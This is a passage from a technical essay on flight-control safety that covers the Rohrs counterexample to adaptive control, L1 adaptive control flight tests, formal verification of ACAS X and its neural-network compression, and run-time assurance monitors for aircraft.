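The growing gain is especially dangerous at 16.1 radians per second, where the lag is 180 degrees. Feedback normally opposes an error, but this lag reverses its sign, so the correction adds to the error. In the simulation, the oscillation and the gains grew steadily until each trip around the loop amplified the wave, and the system then became violently unstable. The gains were still well inside the range that would have been safe if they had been fixed, so checking each set of gains separately would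 have missed the failure. With a command of 0.3 + 2.0 sin(8t), the lag was only 133 degrees and the system settled.

A second route to instability does not need an unusual command. If the command is zero, the reference output is zero too, so e = −y and the update rule becomes

dk/dt = −γy²

The gain can then only fall. If a sensor has a small constant bias *d*, the measured output never reaches zero, so *k* keeps falling until it passes −17 and the loop becomes unstable. The measured output settles near d/(1 − 2k), so *k* takes about 7,200/d² seconds to reach −17 when γ is 1. The loop becomes unstable after about two hours with a bias of 1 unit and after more than eight days with a bias of 0.1, and the output looks almost perfect for most of that time.

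Rohrs and colleagues reported this drift with a constant disturbance and with a sine wave at 5 radians per second. With the sine wave, the output appeared to have settled while one gain was still moving towards instability. However, the disturbances printed in their paper are only a few millionths in size. By the formula above, the constant one would take about 25 million years to destabilise the loop, so the printed size is probably wrong. The drift still follows from the update rule, whatever its speed.

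They found the same infinite-gain behaviour in several other adaptive algorithms, and filtering the output or the error did not fix it. Every real system has some unmodelled fast dynamics and some disturbance, such as electrical hum, so they expected instability with high probability and concluded that none of the algorithms could "be used with confidence" in a practical design.

### Whether the test was fair

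The paper caused an ideological controversy, according to Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*. Karl Åström analysed the counterexample in 1983 and 1984, and Brian Anderson returned to it in 2005. Åström's second paper was about how unmodelled dynamics interact with excitation, which is the variety of movement in the signals the controller learns from.

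The first command was arguably unreasonable. The reference model responds well up to about 3 radians per second, while the command oscillates more than five times faster. At 16.1 radians per second, changing the two gains can make the plant's response larger or smaller, or invert it, but cannot give it the reference model's 79-degree lag. The controller was learning from a signal with no useful information about the behaviour it was supposed to produce. Nguyen also points out in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that a different frequency or different starting gains can make the system stable.

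This objection is weaker against the drift, because a designer can restrict the commands, as Rohrs and colleagues accepted, but cannot choose the disturbances. With a constant command, a whole line of gain pairs gives the same output as the ideal pair, so even a small disturbance can push the gains along that line. A more varied command would let the controller identify the ideal gains. But an aircraft in steady flight may go for a long time without one, and few operators would want to shake the aircraft continually to provide it.

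Hovakimyan and colleagues consider the original explanation incomplete but accept its central point that the algorithms of the time could not limit the range of frequencies over which the control loop acted. This seems fair. The counterexample showed that a correct proof could give no protection against dynamics that engineers routinely leave out, though it did not show that every adaptive controller will fail.

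### Changes to the update rule

Theorists responded by changing how the gains adapt. The basic rule is dk/dt = γye, and each method below changes it for both gains in the same way.

| Method | New rule for *k* | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | γye if the error exceeds e₀, otherwise 0 | Errors below e₀ cannot cause drift | Small errors remain, and the designer must know how large disturbances can be |
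| Leakage, or σ-modification | γye − σk | A constant pull towards zero keeps bounded disturbances from causing endless drift | The pull also moves correct gains away from their best values |
| e-modification | γye − ν\|e\|k | The pull limits drift but fades when the error is small | Tracking still suffers when an error persists |
| Projection | γye, but with no movement past preset limits | The gains stay within those limits | The designer must know a safe range in advance |
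| Slower adaptation | Smaller γ, or γye/(1 + y²) | The gains change more slowly | Drift continues at a lower speed |

In the sensor-bias example, leakage stops the gain where the downward push γy² equals the upward pull σ|k|. Whether that point lies above −17 depends on σ and the size of the bias. Projection is more direct, since a lower limit of −5 would stop this drift. But the 16.1-radian failure began with gains in a range that is safe when they are fixed, so keeping them in such a range does not by itself prevent that failure.

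These guarantees also hold only under the assumptions of each proof. Leakage can guarantee that a gain remains finite, but a pilot also needs the aircraft to follow commands well and to avoid large temporary errors, which a finite gain does not ensure.

Faster adaptation corrects a sudden failure sooner but makes the loop more sensitive to delay. Nguyen shows that, for a simple plant, the longest delay standard MRAC can tolerate shrinks to zero as γ increases without limit. In his simulation of fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds was enough to destabilise the loop.

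His alternative, the optimal control modification, uses the rule dk/dt = γ(ye − νy²k). When adaptation is very fast, the controller behaves like one with a fixed feedback gain of −2/ν, so engineers can analyse it with ordinary linear methods. For the Rohrs plant, ν must exceed 0.117, which corresponds to the same limit of about −17 for *k*. With ν = 0.426, the loop has a phase margin of 45 degrees, so it can tolerate that much extra phase lag before becoming unstable.

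This is a more systematic way to choose the setting than trial and error, which Nguyen says the σ- and e-modifications require. But his calculation used the full transfer function, including the dynamics the designer was assumed not to know. For a real aircraft, an engineer would still need some bound on what the model leaves out. The output also no longer follows the reference model exactly.

### L1 adaptive control

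L1 adaptive control, developed by Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao, estimates disturbances quickly, then uses a low-pass filter to remove rapid changes from the estimate before using it to control the aircraft. Its developers argue that this lets designers speed up adaptation without making the aircraft less robust, up to the limits of the computer and sensors.

Dobrokhodov and colleagues flew a version on a small unmanned aircraft. If *p* is the predicted turn rate and *w* is the estimated disturbance, their controller works as follows:

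- Prediction: dp/dt = −1.5p + 1.5(u + w)
- Estimation: dw/dt = −30,000(p − y), with *w* kept between −1 and 1 radian per second
- Control: u = r − filtered *w*

The filter passes changes slower than about 0.6 radians per second and weakens faster ones. The name L1 comes from the condition for stability, which uses the L1 norm. A system's L1 norm is the total area under the absolute value of its response to a brief pulse, and it gives the largest possible ratio of peak output to peak input. The developers prove that the system is stable if the product of two quantities is less than 1. The first is an L1 norm that depends on the plant and the filter, and the second is a bound on how sharply the disturbance can vary with the output.

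MRAC multiplies the measured output by changing gains, which can drift. This controller only adds *w* to the control signal. Unless *w* reaches its limits, the controller is linear with fixed coefficients, so it has no feedback gain that can drift in the way Rohrs and his colleagues described.

### The Rohrs test in flight

The aircraft already had a commercial autopilot that could follow turn-rate commands. The team added each adaptive controller on top, where it could alter the commands that the autopilot received. They tuned standard MRAC and L1 to perform similarly on slow commands and to tolerate a similar delay of about 0.15 seconds. In software, they then inserted extra dynamics between the aircraft's measured response and the adaptive controller:

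2.25/(s² + 1.35s + 2.25)

These dynamics were more challenging than those in the original counterexample because they were slower and less damped. With them, the response lagged by 180 degrees at about 1.6 radians per second. The team commanded a steady turn plus an oscillation at that frequency.

| Controller | Result in flight |
|---|---|
| Standard MRAC | The gains drifted, and commands to the autopilot exceeded 100 degrees per second in both directions |
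| MRAC with e-modification | Stable, but the aircraft did not follow even the steady part of the command |
| L1 | Stable; the aircraft followed the steady part but not the oscillation |

In another flight, the team let standard MRAC become unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds. When they slowed the oscillating command to 0.3 radians per second, the aircraft under L1 followed it, and tracking worsened gradually as the frequency rose. Standard MRAC was less predictable, and its gains slowly diverged in flight even without the artificial dynamics.

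Simulations with the real autopilot and flight computer showed that a short test could easily miss such instability. In one, the team added a lightly damped vibration and a strong disturbance at 10 radians per second. Standard MRAC recovered after about ten seconds. When they removed the disturbance and applied it again, the gains began to drift immediately and the system became unstable. In another, they locked the left aileron. MRAC adapted within 20 seconds, but lost stability when the aileron started working again. L1 adapted to each change in about 15 seconds.

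The aileron test does not show much need for adaptation, though, because the autopilot alone also recovered from the locked aileron in about 20 seconds. The adaptive controller could contribute more in an earlier test, for which the team had deliberately tuned the autopilot badly.

The flight results are good evidence that this L1 controller resists the instability that affected standard MRAC, but weaker evidence that it is the best choice. The experimenters included L1's developers, although they also included Lena Valavani, who co-wrote the original counterexample. The team flew only one modified form of MRAC and acknowledged that further tuning might have improved its tracking. They said they tested MRAC to check that the set-up reproduced known failures.

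Petros Ioannou and other adaptive-control researchers have criticised the broader claims for L1, arguing that the added filter can reduce stability margins and performance compared with MRAC, and that very high adaptation rates make the equations difficult to solve reliably on a computer. The flight design partly supports both concerns. L1 did not follow the fast command because the filter removed the necessary correction, and the team chose a time step of 0.01 seconds partly to keep the fast estimator numerically stable. Hovakimyan and colleagues treat the filter as a deliberate compromise. They argue that no controller can correct errors faster than its control channel allows, so the designer should choose that limit openly. This is a better answer to the complaint about tracking than to the one about stability margins, which depend on the plant and have to be checked for each design.

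L1's designers had also set the bounds on the estimate *w* too tightly. In turbulence, *w* reached those bounds and the controller produced small oscillations for about three seconds. The aircraft remained stable, and wider bounds would probably have prevented the oscillations, but the guarantee depends on choosing the right bounds before take-off.

The autopilot's own limits on the commands it accepted kept the aircraft from entering an abnormal flight condition when MRAC commanded turns of more than 100 degrees per second. Adams had no equivalent protection in the X-15-3, where the adaptive controller could drive the control surfaces themselves to the end of their travel.

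## Collision avoidance: flaws found in ACAS X and its neural-network copy

The X-15-3's controller chose its gains in flight, so nobody could inspect them beforehand. When another aircraft comes too close, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) looks up the best manoeuvre in a table of scores computed before take-off for millions of situations. Researchers could therefore check the table point by point while the FAA was still developing the system, and they found billions of combinations for which a different manoeuvre would have been safer. Other researchers compressed the table for unmanned aircraft into neural networks. The networks did well in random simulations, but a search that worked backwards from collisions found cases in which they steered an aircraft into danger.

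### Optimising a table of advisories

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Large passenger aircraft already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues climb or descend commands that pilots must follow. The Air Current cites an FAA estimate that the risk of midair collision has fallen by 90% since the US began requiring TCAS, partly because of the system.

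Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand, from the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, they specify what the system should achieve, and a computer works out the advisories. The main aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action and chance:

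1. A few numbers describe each situation, such as the distance between the aircraft, their speeds, their difference in height and the previous advisory.
2. A statistical model gives the probability of each situation that could follow a second later, with or without an advisory.
3. The designers set a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for disturbing the pilot.
4. The computer works backwards from the end of an encounter, giving every advisory in every situation a score.

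If *s* is the situation, *a* the advisory, r(s, a) the immediate penalty (a negative number) and P the probability of moving to a new situation s′, the score is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the best score available in the new situation, averaged over everything that might happen. In flight, the system interpolates between points in the table, adjusts the scores for things the table leaves out, such as the ground, and picks the advisory with the highest score.

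Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an advisory. The system should then give the advisory only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The optimised table therefore allows some risk by design. It may also contain an advisory that does badly in one possible future because it does better in several more likely ones.

### Safe regions

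Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the system's developers to analyse run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa is the variant for large crewed aircraft and gives only vertical advisories. For each advisory, they calculated the positions from which it is certain to prevent a near collision, and called these its safe region. They could not prove that the system prevents every near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to work.

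Their model has both aircraft flying straight, as seen from above. The intruder, meaning the other aircraft, also keeps a constant vertical speed. When the pilot receives an advisory to climb, the aircraft changes its vertical speed with an acceleration *a* of at least a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. If it starts with vertical speed *v* and the advisory demands at least *c*, then after *t* seconds it has climbed at least

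- vt + ½at², until it reaches the required speed at t = (c − v)/a
- ct − (c − v)²/(2a), from then on

The intruder is in the safe region if it is more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. For an advisory to descend or stop climbing, the same calculation applies with up and down reversed. To allow for a slow reaction, the pilot in the model may accelerate upward or downward, by no more than a third of gravity, before complying. When the system gives no advisory, the situation counts as safe only if an advisory one second later would still work.

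The researchers used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved that an aircraft that starts in a safe region and follows the advisory avoids a near collision. They also turned the safety condition, which must hold at every moment, into an equivalent set of inequalities, so checking a point in the table took only arithmetic.

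There were 648,591,384,375 points to check, one for each combination of 187 directions and 37 speeds of relative motion, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the previous advisory. A point was a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and a different advisory would have passed.

| Pilot's response | Safe, or no advisory would pass | Counterexamples |
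|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Immediate | 633.0 billion (97.6%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

The 2.3% is a share of points in a table and does not directly measure how often aircraft would collide. The points are closer together where the designers expected danger, and a very unusual combination of speeds counts as much as a common one. The other 97.7% of points are not all safe, because they include those where no advisory would have passed.

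### An advisory that caused a near collision

In one counterexample, the intruder was 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the aircraft were closing horizontally at 180 feet per second. The intruder was descending at 3,000 feet per minute and the pilot's own aircraft was climbing at the same rate. The table's advisory was "do not climb". With an immediate response, the encounter would go as follows (heights are measured from where the pilot's aircraft started):

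| Time (seconds) | Horizontal distance (feet) | Intruder's height (feet) | Own height, obeying (feet) | Own height, still climbing (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.2 | 2,880 | 889 | 155 | 311 |
| 12 | 1,840 | 600 | 155 | 600 |
| 19.4 | 500 | 228 | 155 | 972 |
| 20.9 | 240 | 155 | 155 | 1,045 |
| 22.2 | 0 | 89 | 155 | 1,111 |

A pilot who obeys the advisory levels off after six seconds, 155 feet up. The intruder descends through that height 240 feet away, then passes directly underneath, about 66 feet below. A pilot who ignored the advisory and kept climbing would have crossed the intruder's height about 9 seconds earlier, with 1,840 feet between them. That pilot would have been about 1,020 feet above the intruder when it passed underneath. An advisory to maintain the climb would also have passed the test.

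Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally. At the time of publication, the ACAS X team was improving the timing calculation.

In other counterexamples, the table failed to give an advisory. In one, the intruder was 1,000 feet above, 150 feet away horizontally and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot had started climbing during the next second, even the strongest available order to descend would then have come too late. The researchers passed such cases to the designers and proposed using them as simulation tests. They report that discussing the counterexamples had already improved the design.

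### Limits of the comparison

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples would not have led to a near collision in flight. The model assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X updates its advisory every second and would often have corrected the first one. The researchers thought their worst-case assumptions probably caused false alarms among the cases of missing advisories. Some of the table's advisories may also be sensible precautions in case the intruder turns or changes speed, which the model does not allow.

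The comparison could also miss dangers. It assumed perfect sensors and left out intruders that turn or have their own collision avoidance system, as well as the adjustments that ACAS X makes to its scores in flight. It also checked only the points in the table, but real encounters almost always fall between them. Interpolating between points can produce an advisory that is best at none of them. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so "level off" has the highest score.

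The team discussed three ways of using the safe regions in ACAS X. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories when they optimise the table, though they would have to decide how heavily. They could add a penalty to the adjustments made in flight, which would fit easily into the existing system. Or they could install a separate check that replaces any advisory outside its safe region. This check gives the clearest guarantee, if the encounter fits the model's assumptions, but adds another component to the aircraft.

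A table with many counterexamples can still improve safety. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared another version of ACAS Xa with the current TCAS in simulated encounters. When pilots followed the advisories, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% larger than that of TCAS, depending on whether the intruders broadcast their positions. These results are better evidence about overall risk than the number of counterexamples, because the simulations measured how encounters ended. The counterexamples are more useful to a designer, since each one identifies a situation to examine.

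### Compressing the table for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can also avoid collisions by turning. Its horizontal table has five possible advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no action, and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Seven inputs determine the choice:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction to the intruder
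- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The optimisation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Even after the designers removed most of the points, the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A neural network calculates its outputs from its inputs using a set of adjustable numbers, so the aircraft has to store only those numbers. Here they took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the table.

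The network could copy the table's scores closely and still choose a different advisory, because in many situations the best two advisories have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can reverse their order. With an ordinary training method, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by adding a penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high.

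A single network was also 50 times slower than the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruder aircraft every second. Forty-five smaller networks replaced it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. This solved the speed problem, but the first set of networks produced 25% more near collisions than the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

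| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 4.75% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.564 | 4.35% |
| After also training on adjusted advisories | 1.451 | 3.14% |

The table contained a sudden penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Because a neural network produces smooth outputs, it fitted this jump badly, which also made its other scores less accurate. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it separately.

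The other problem was that the adjustments ACAS Xu makes to its scores in flight often failed to change the network's choice when they would have changed the table's. This happened because training had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the rest. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks to match the table's advisories after adjustment.

The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table (1,451 against 1,472 if every encounter is counted equally), but the difference is small enough to be chance. The networks may also have prevented some near collisions and caused others, which these totals would not show. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every situation and suggested mathematical verification as the next step.

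### Checking one output at a time

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had already applied such a method to an early prototype of the 45 networks. Each network had 300 units, each of which added up its weighted inputs and output the sum if it was positive or zero otherwise. If an analyst knew which units would output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But any of the 300 units could output zero, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

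The Reluplex program avoids trying nearly all of them. It searches for an input that breaks a stated requirement, at first letting some units violate their rule and then repairing the violations one by one. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after that unit has needed five repairs. Settling about a tenth of the units this way often settled all the others. If the search rules out every possibility, no input in the specified range breaks the requirement, including inputs between test points.

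| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Held in 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Held in 1 network, failed in 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Held in all 42 networks tested |
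| Advisories are consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a close intruder from the left (four versions) | Held in the one network tested for each |
| With large vertical separation, there is never a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed in the one network tested |

In the last failure, the network's output really did differ from the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last for a distant intruder if the aircraft is already turning. These 35 were failures of validation, because the requirement itself was wrong.

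The program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues checked for accumulated rounding errors and corrected them, but acknowledged that the results were still not certain. A more serious limitation is that every requirement in the table concerns a single output. A network that always orders a turn when the intruder is ahead would pass, even if it turned the aircraft the wrong way or changed direction every second until the two collided. To rule that out, the analysis must include the aircraft's movement and every later advisory.

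### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole closed loop under conditions made as easy as possible for the networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at a constant speed. A real system has to cope with much worse, so it should at least be safe under these conditions.

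Following every possible encounter forwards would take too long, so they started from near collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is possible because each advisory fixes the rate of turn.
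3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the networks on the rounded values and kept only the situations in which the networks would really have given that advisory.
4. They repeated the previous two steps until either no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range.
5. If they reached that distance, they had found a route to a near collision. They then replayed it with the original networks and without rounding.

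If a replay ended safely, they made the grid finer and tried again. With the first grid, they usually found a genuine near collision in less than a minute. They describe four in detail:

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks ordered a turn almost as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
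| 114 | 1,100 | The networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | As vertical separation shrank to nothing, the networks kept ordering a right turn until the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The order switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near collision |

The second case is the most worrying. The intruder approached from almost directly behind at the same height, and the slower aircraft was already moving clear of its path. The starting positions imply that the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned. The networks ordered a right turn when the intruder was still 54,500 feet away and kept the slower aircraft turning for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees. The two aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

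The fourth case probably arises because the networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can appear at either end of this scale. When the intruder drifted across the line directly behind the aircraft, its position hardly changed, but the input jumped by nearly 360 degrees. At that moment the order changed from left to right. A designer could avoid the jump by describing the direction with two coordinates instead of an angle.

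The usual measure of a collision avoidance system is the number of near collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran argue that this measure can hide cases like the turn back into the intruder's path. The total can fall even if the system itself causes some near collisions.

### What random simulation missed

To see whether simulation would have found the same flaws, Bak and Tran simulated the networks in encounters with random starting positions and speeds across the whole operating range. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, as many as in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same height and 100 with the vertical separation changing.

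| | Same height | Vertical separation changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average near collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest own aircraft in a near collision, simulation | 452 feet per second | 343 feet per second |
| Fastest own aircraft in a near collision, backward search | 882 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

With an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none (e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93). A team that ran one batch with the vertical separation changing would therefore probably have seen no near collisions. By the rule of three, the team could then conclude only that the failure rate was probably below one in 500,000 encounters.

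The backward search found a near collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. In the 150 million same-height simulations, the slowest intruder involved in a near collision was flying at 928 feet per second, so engineers relying on those simulations alone might have concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous.

These rates do not estimate the danger in real airspace. The random starting points made a slow drone meeting an intruder near the speed of sound as likely as any other encounter, though such meetings are probably rare. The simulations by Julian and colleagues used more realistic encounters, with manoeuvring intruders and noisy sensors, and produced near collisions about ten times as often as the same-height batches. But their total does not separate near collisions caused by the noise from those caused by the network. Bak and Tran removed the noise, so the near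 collisions they found must have come from the networks' decisions or from the limits of what the system could do at that range and speed.

### A proof for rounded inputs

Most of the near collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the operating envelope by requiring the aircraft carrying the system to fly at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The intruder could fly at any speed from 0 to 1,200 feet per second. They also refined the grid to steps of 250 feet in position, 50 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This time, every backward search ended without reaching a starting point outside the system's range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

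The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs to this grid before running the networks. The original networks receive unrounded values and could give a different advisory between two grid points, so their safety at these speeds remains unproved. A manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft, but this would make decisions slightly coarser. The networks would then behave like a large table again, but would take up little memory because the aircraft would calculate each entry as needed.

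The analysis also checked for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at the maximum permitted speed close at 2,400 feet per second, so one could cross the other's 1,000-foot zone between two checks. Bak and Tran chose one-second checks for simplicity and describe how to extend the method to continuous time, but their published proof does not cover the time between checks.

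The permitted speeds are extremely high for an unmanned aircraft, and the safe range had little margin. When Bak and Tran allowed speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system failed, and with a finer grid they found the near collision at 964 feet per second in the original networks. They also proved in about a minute that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. These speeds are closer to how a drone might fly, but the proof covers only that one pair.

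### Keeping the table where the networks fail

If the networks are wrong only in known situations, the aircraft can use the original table in those situations. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) presents a hybrid design that uses the table this way, which is an example of run-time assurance.

The researchers divided the encounters into boxes, using the points of the table as corners. For each box, verification programs calculated every advisory the networks could give anywhere inside it. The networks passed if the table could give all of those advisories in the same box. A fast program that overestimates the range of possible outputs cleared many boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar program then spent between 48 and 63 hours on the rest.

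The aircraft carries a list of the boxes that failed, together with the part of the table that covers them. Every second, a checking module finds the box that matches the current encounter. It uses the table if the box is on the list and the networks otherwise.

The size of the list depended heavily on how the networks were trained. Damour and colleagues wanted an exact copy of the table, so they trained new networks on all of its points and encouraged overfitting, a close match to the training data that engineers normally try to avoid. The list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for the earlier networks, which at 24 bytes a box is about 40,000 of the 304,000 boxes. For the new networks, it took up about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes.

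This is a stronger approach than relying on the networks' good average performance, but Damour and colleagues demonstrated it only for aircraft at the same height, flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. They considered this usually the worst case. That assumption looks doubtful because most of the near collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a large difference in speed. Covering all speeds would require about 37 billion boxes, some 120,000 times as many, and at the same pace the slower programs would need centuries of computing time.

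The hybrid also treats the table as correct. Where the table gives a bad advisory, a perfect copy gives the same one, and the safety net does not intervene because the two agree. Jeannin and colleagues had found bad advisories in the table for crewed aircraft by checking it against how the aircraft move. A manufacturer using the hybrid would still need to do the same check.

### Prototypes and systems in service

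The flaws in this section were all found in versions under development. Jeannin and colleagues tested a development version of the ACAS Xa table. Katz and colleagues tested an early prototype of the networks, as did Bak and Tran. The networks were proposed in research as a replacement for the ACAS Xu table, but the standard for ACAS Xu uses tables.

Airliners in 2026 still use TCAS, whose latest standard is TCAS II version 7.1. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that ACAS Xa is approved for use in European airspace but that no aircraft yet carries it. Jeannin and colleagues had expected it to enter service around 2020. ACSS, an American manufacturer, plans to certify ACAS Xu equipment in 2027 and a version for helicopters around 2029.

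In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision, which happened below the height at which TCAS stops giving advisories, increased the pressure to adopt ACAS X. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS, and study whether ACAS X could safely give advisories at lower heights. In November 2026, members of Congress agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast (Walsh, 2026). Under the rules in force when AIN reported in June, only entirely new aircraft types will need ACAS Xa, and ACSS expects it to come into use between 2035 and 2040.

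## Untrusted controllers in real aircraft: Auto GCAS and the X-62A

Run-time assurance, which replaces or alters a controller's unsafe commands during operation, lets an aircraft fly with a controller that nobody has shown to be safe. The hybrid ACAS Xu design is only a research proposal, but the US Air Force already relies on run-time assurance in flight. Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 out of a dive when the pilot does not, and automatic cut-outs have allowed learned controllers to fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights.

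Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual parts:

- a primary controller, which does the main job and can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot
- a monitor, which watches the state of the aircraft and the primary controller's commands
- a backup controller, which performs a simple recovery such as levelling the wings and pulling up
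- a switching rule, which determines whose command reaches the control surfaces

The monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can rewrite that controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. This is a large advantage when the controller is a neural network that changes every few days.

### Acceptable now, but already lost

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that is acceptable now. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which a given controller can keep the system in the constraint set for all future time. A monitor that intervenes only after the car leaves the constraint set is too late to prevent the crash.

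The same is true of an aircraft sinking towards flat ground at 100 metres per second. Suppose it takes half a second to respond to a command to pull up, and then accelerates upward at 40 m/s² after subtracting gravity. This is roughly what a 5 g pull provides. The height it needs is

- 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres during the delay
- 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 metres while it stops sinking

Below 175 metres this recovery fails, even though the aircraft is still in the air and has broken no rule. The monitor therefore has to act above 175 metres, plus a margin for errors in the measurements and the model. The second distance grows with the square of the speed, and at 200 metres per second the aircraft would need 600 metres to recover.

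For a problem this simple, an engineer can write down the safe set before take-off. A real aircraft has too many variables for that, so its computer can instead repeatedly simulate the recovery from the current state during the flight and check that the path stays clear of danger. Because the simulation can't run forever, it must end in a condition that the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle at a safe height.

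### Switching and filtering

The Simplex architecture uses the backup as an all-or-nothing replacement. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the computer repeats these steps many times during a flight:

1. It takes the primary controller's command and calculates where that command would put the aircraft at the next check.
2. It tests whether the backup could still recover the aircraft from there.
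3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it uses the backup's command.

If the aircraft starts in the safe set, it never leaves. Every command that passes the test leads to another state from which the backup works. When a command fails the test, the backup still works from the present state, because the previous check established that. This argument assumes nothing about the primary controller, which could be issuing random commands.

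However, control can switch rapidly between the backup and the primary controller if the backup brings the aircraft just inside the safe set and the primary controller then pushes it out again. A designer can prevent this by making the backup keep control until some release condition is met.

An optimising filter intervenes more gradually. It needs a barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. If *u* is the command sent to the aircraft, the filter solves this problem at every moment:

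minimise |u − u_requested|² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

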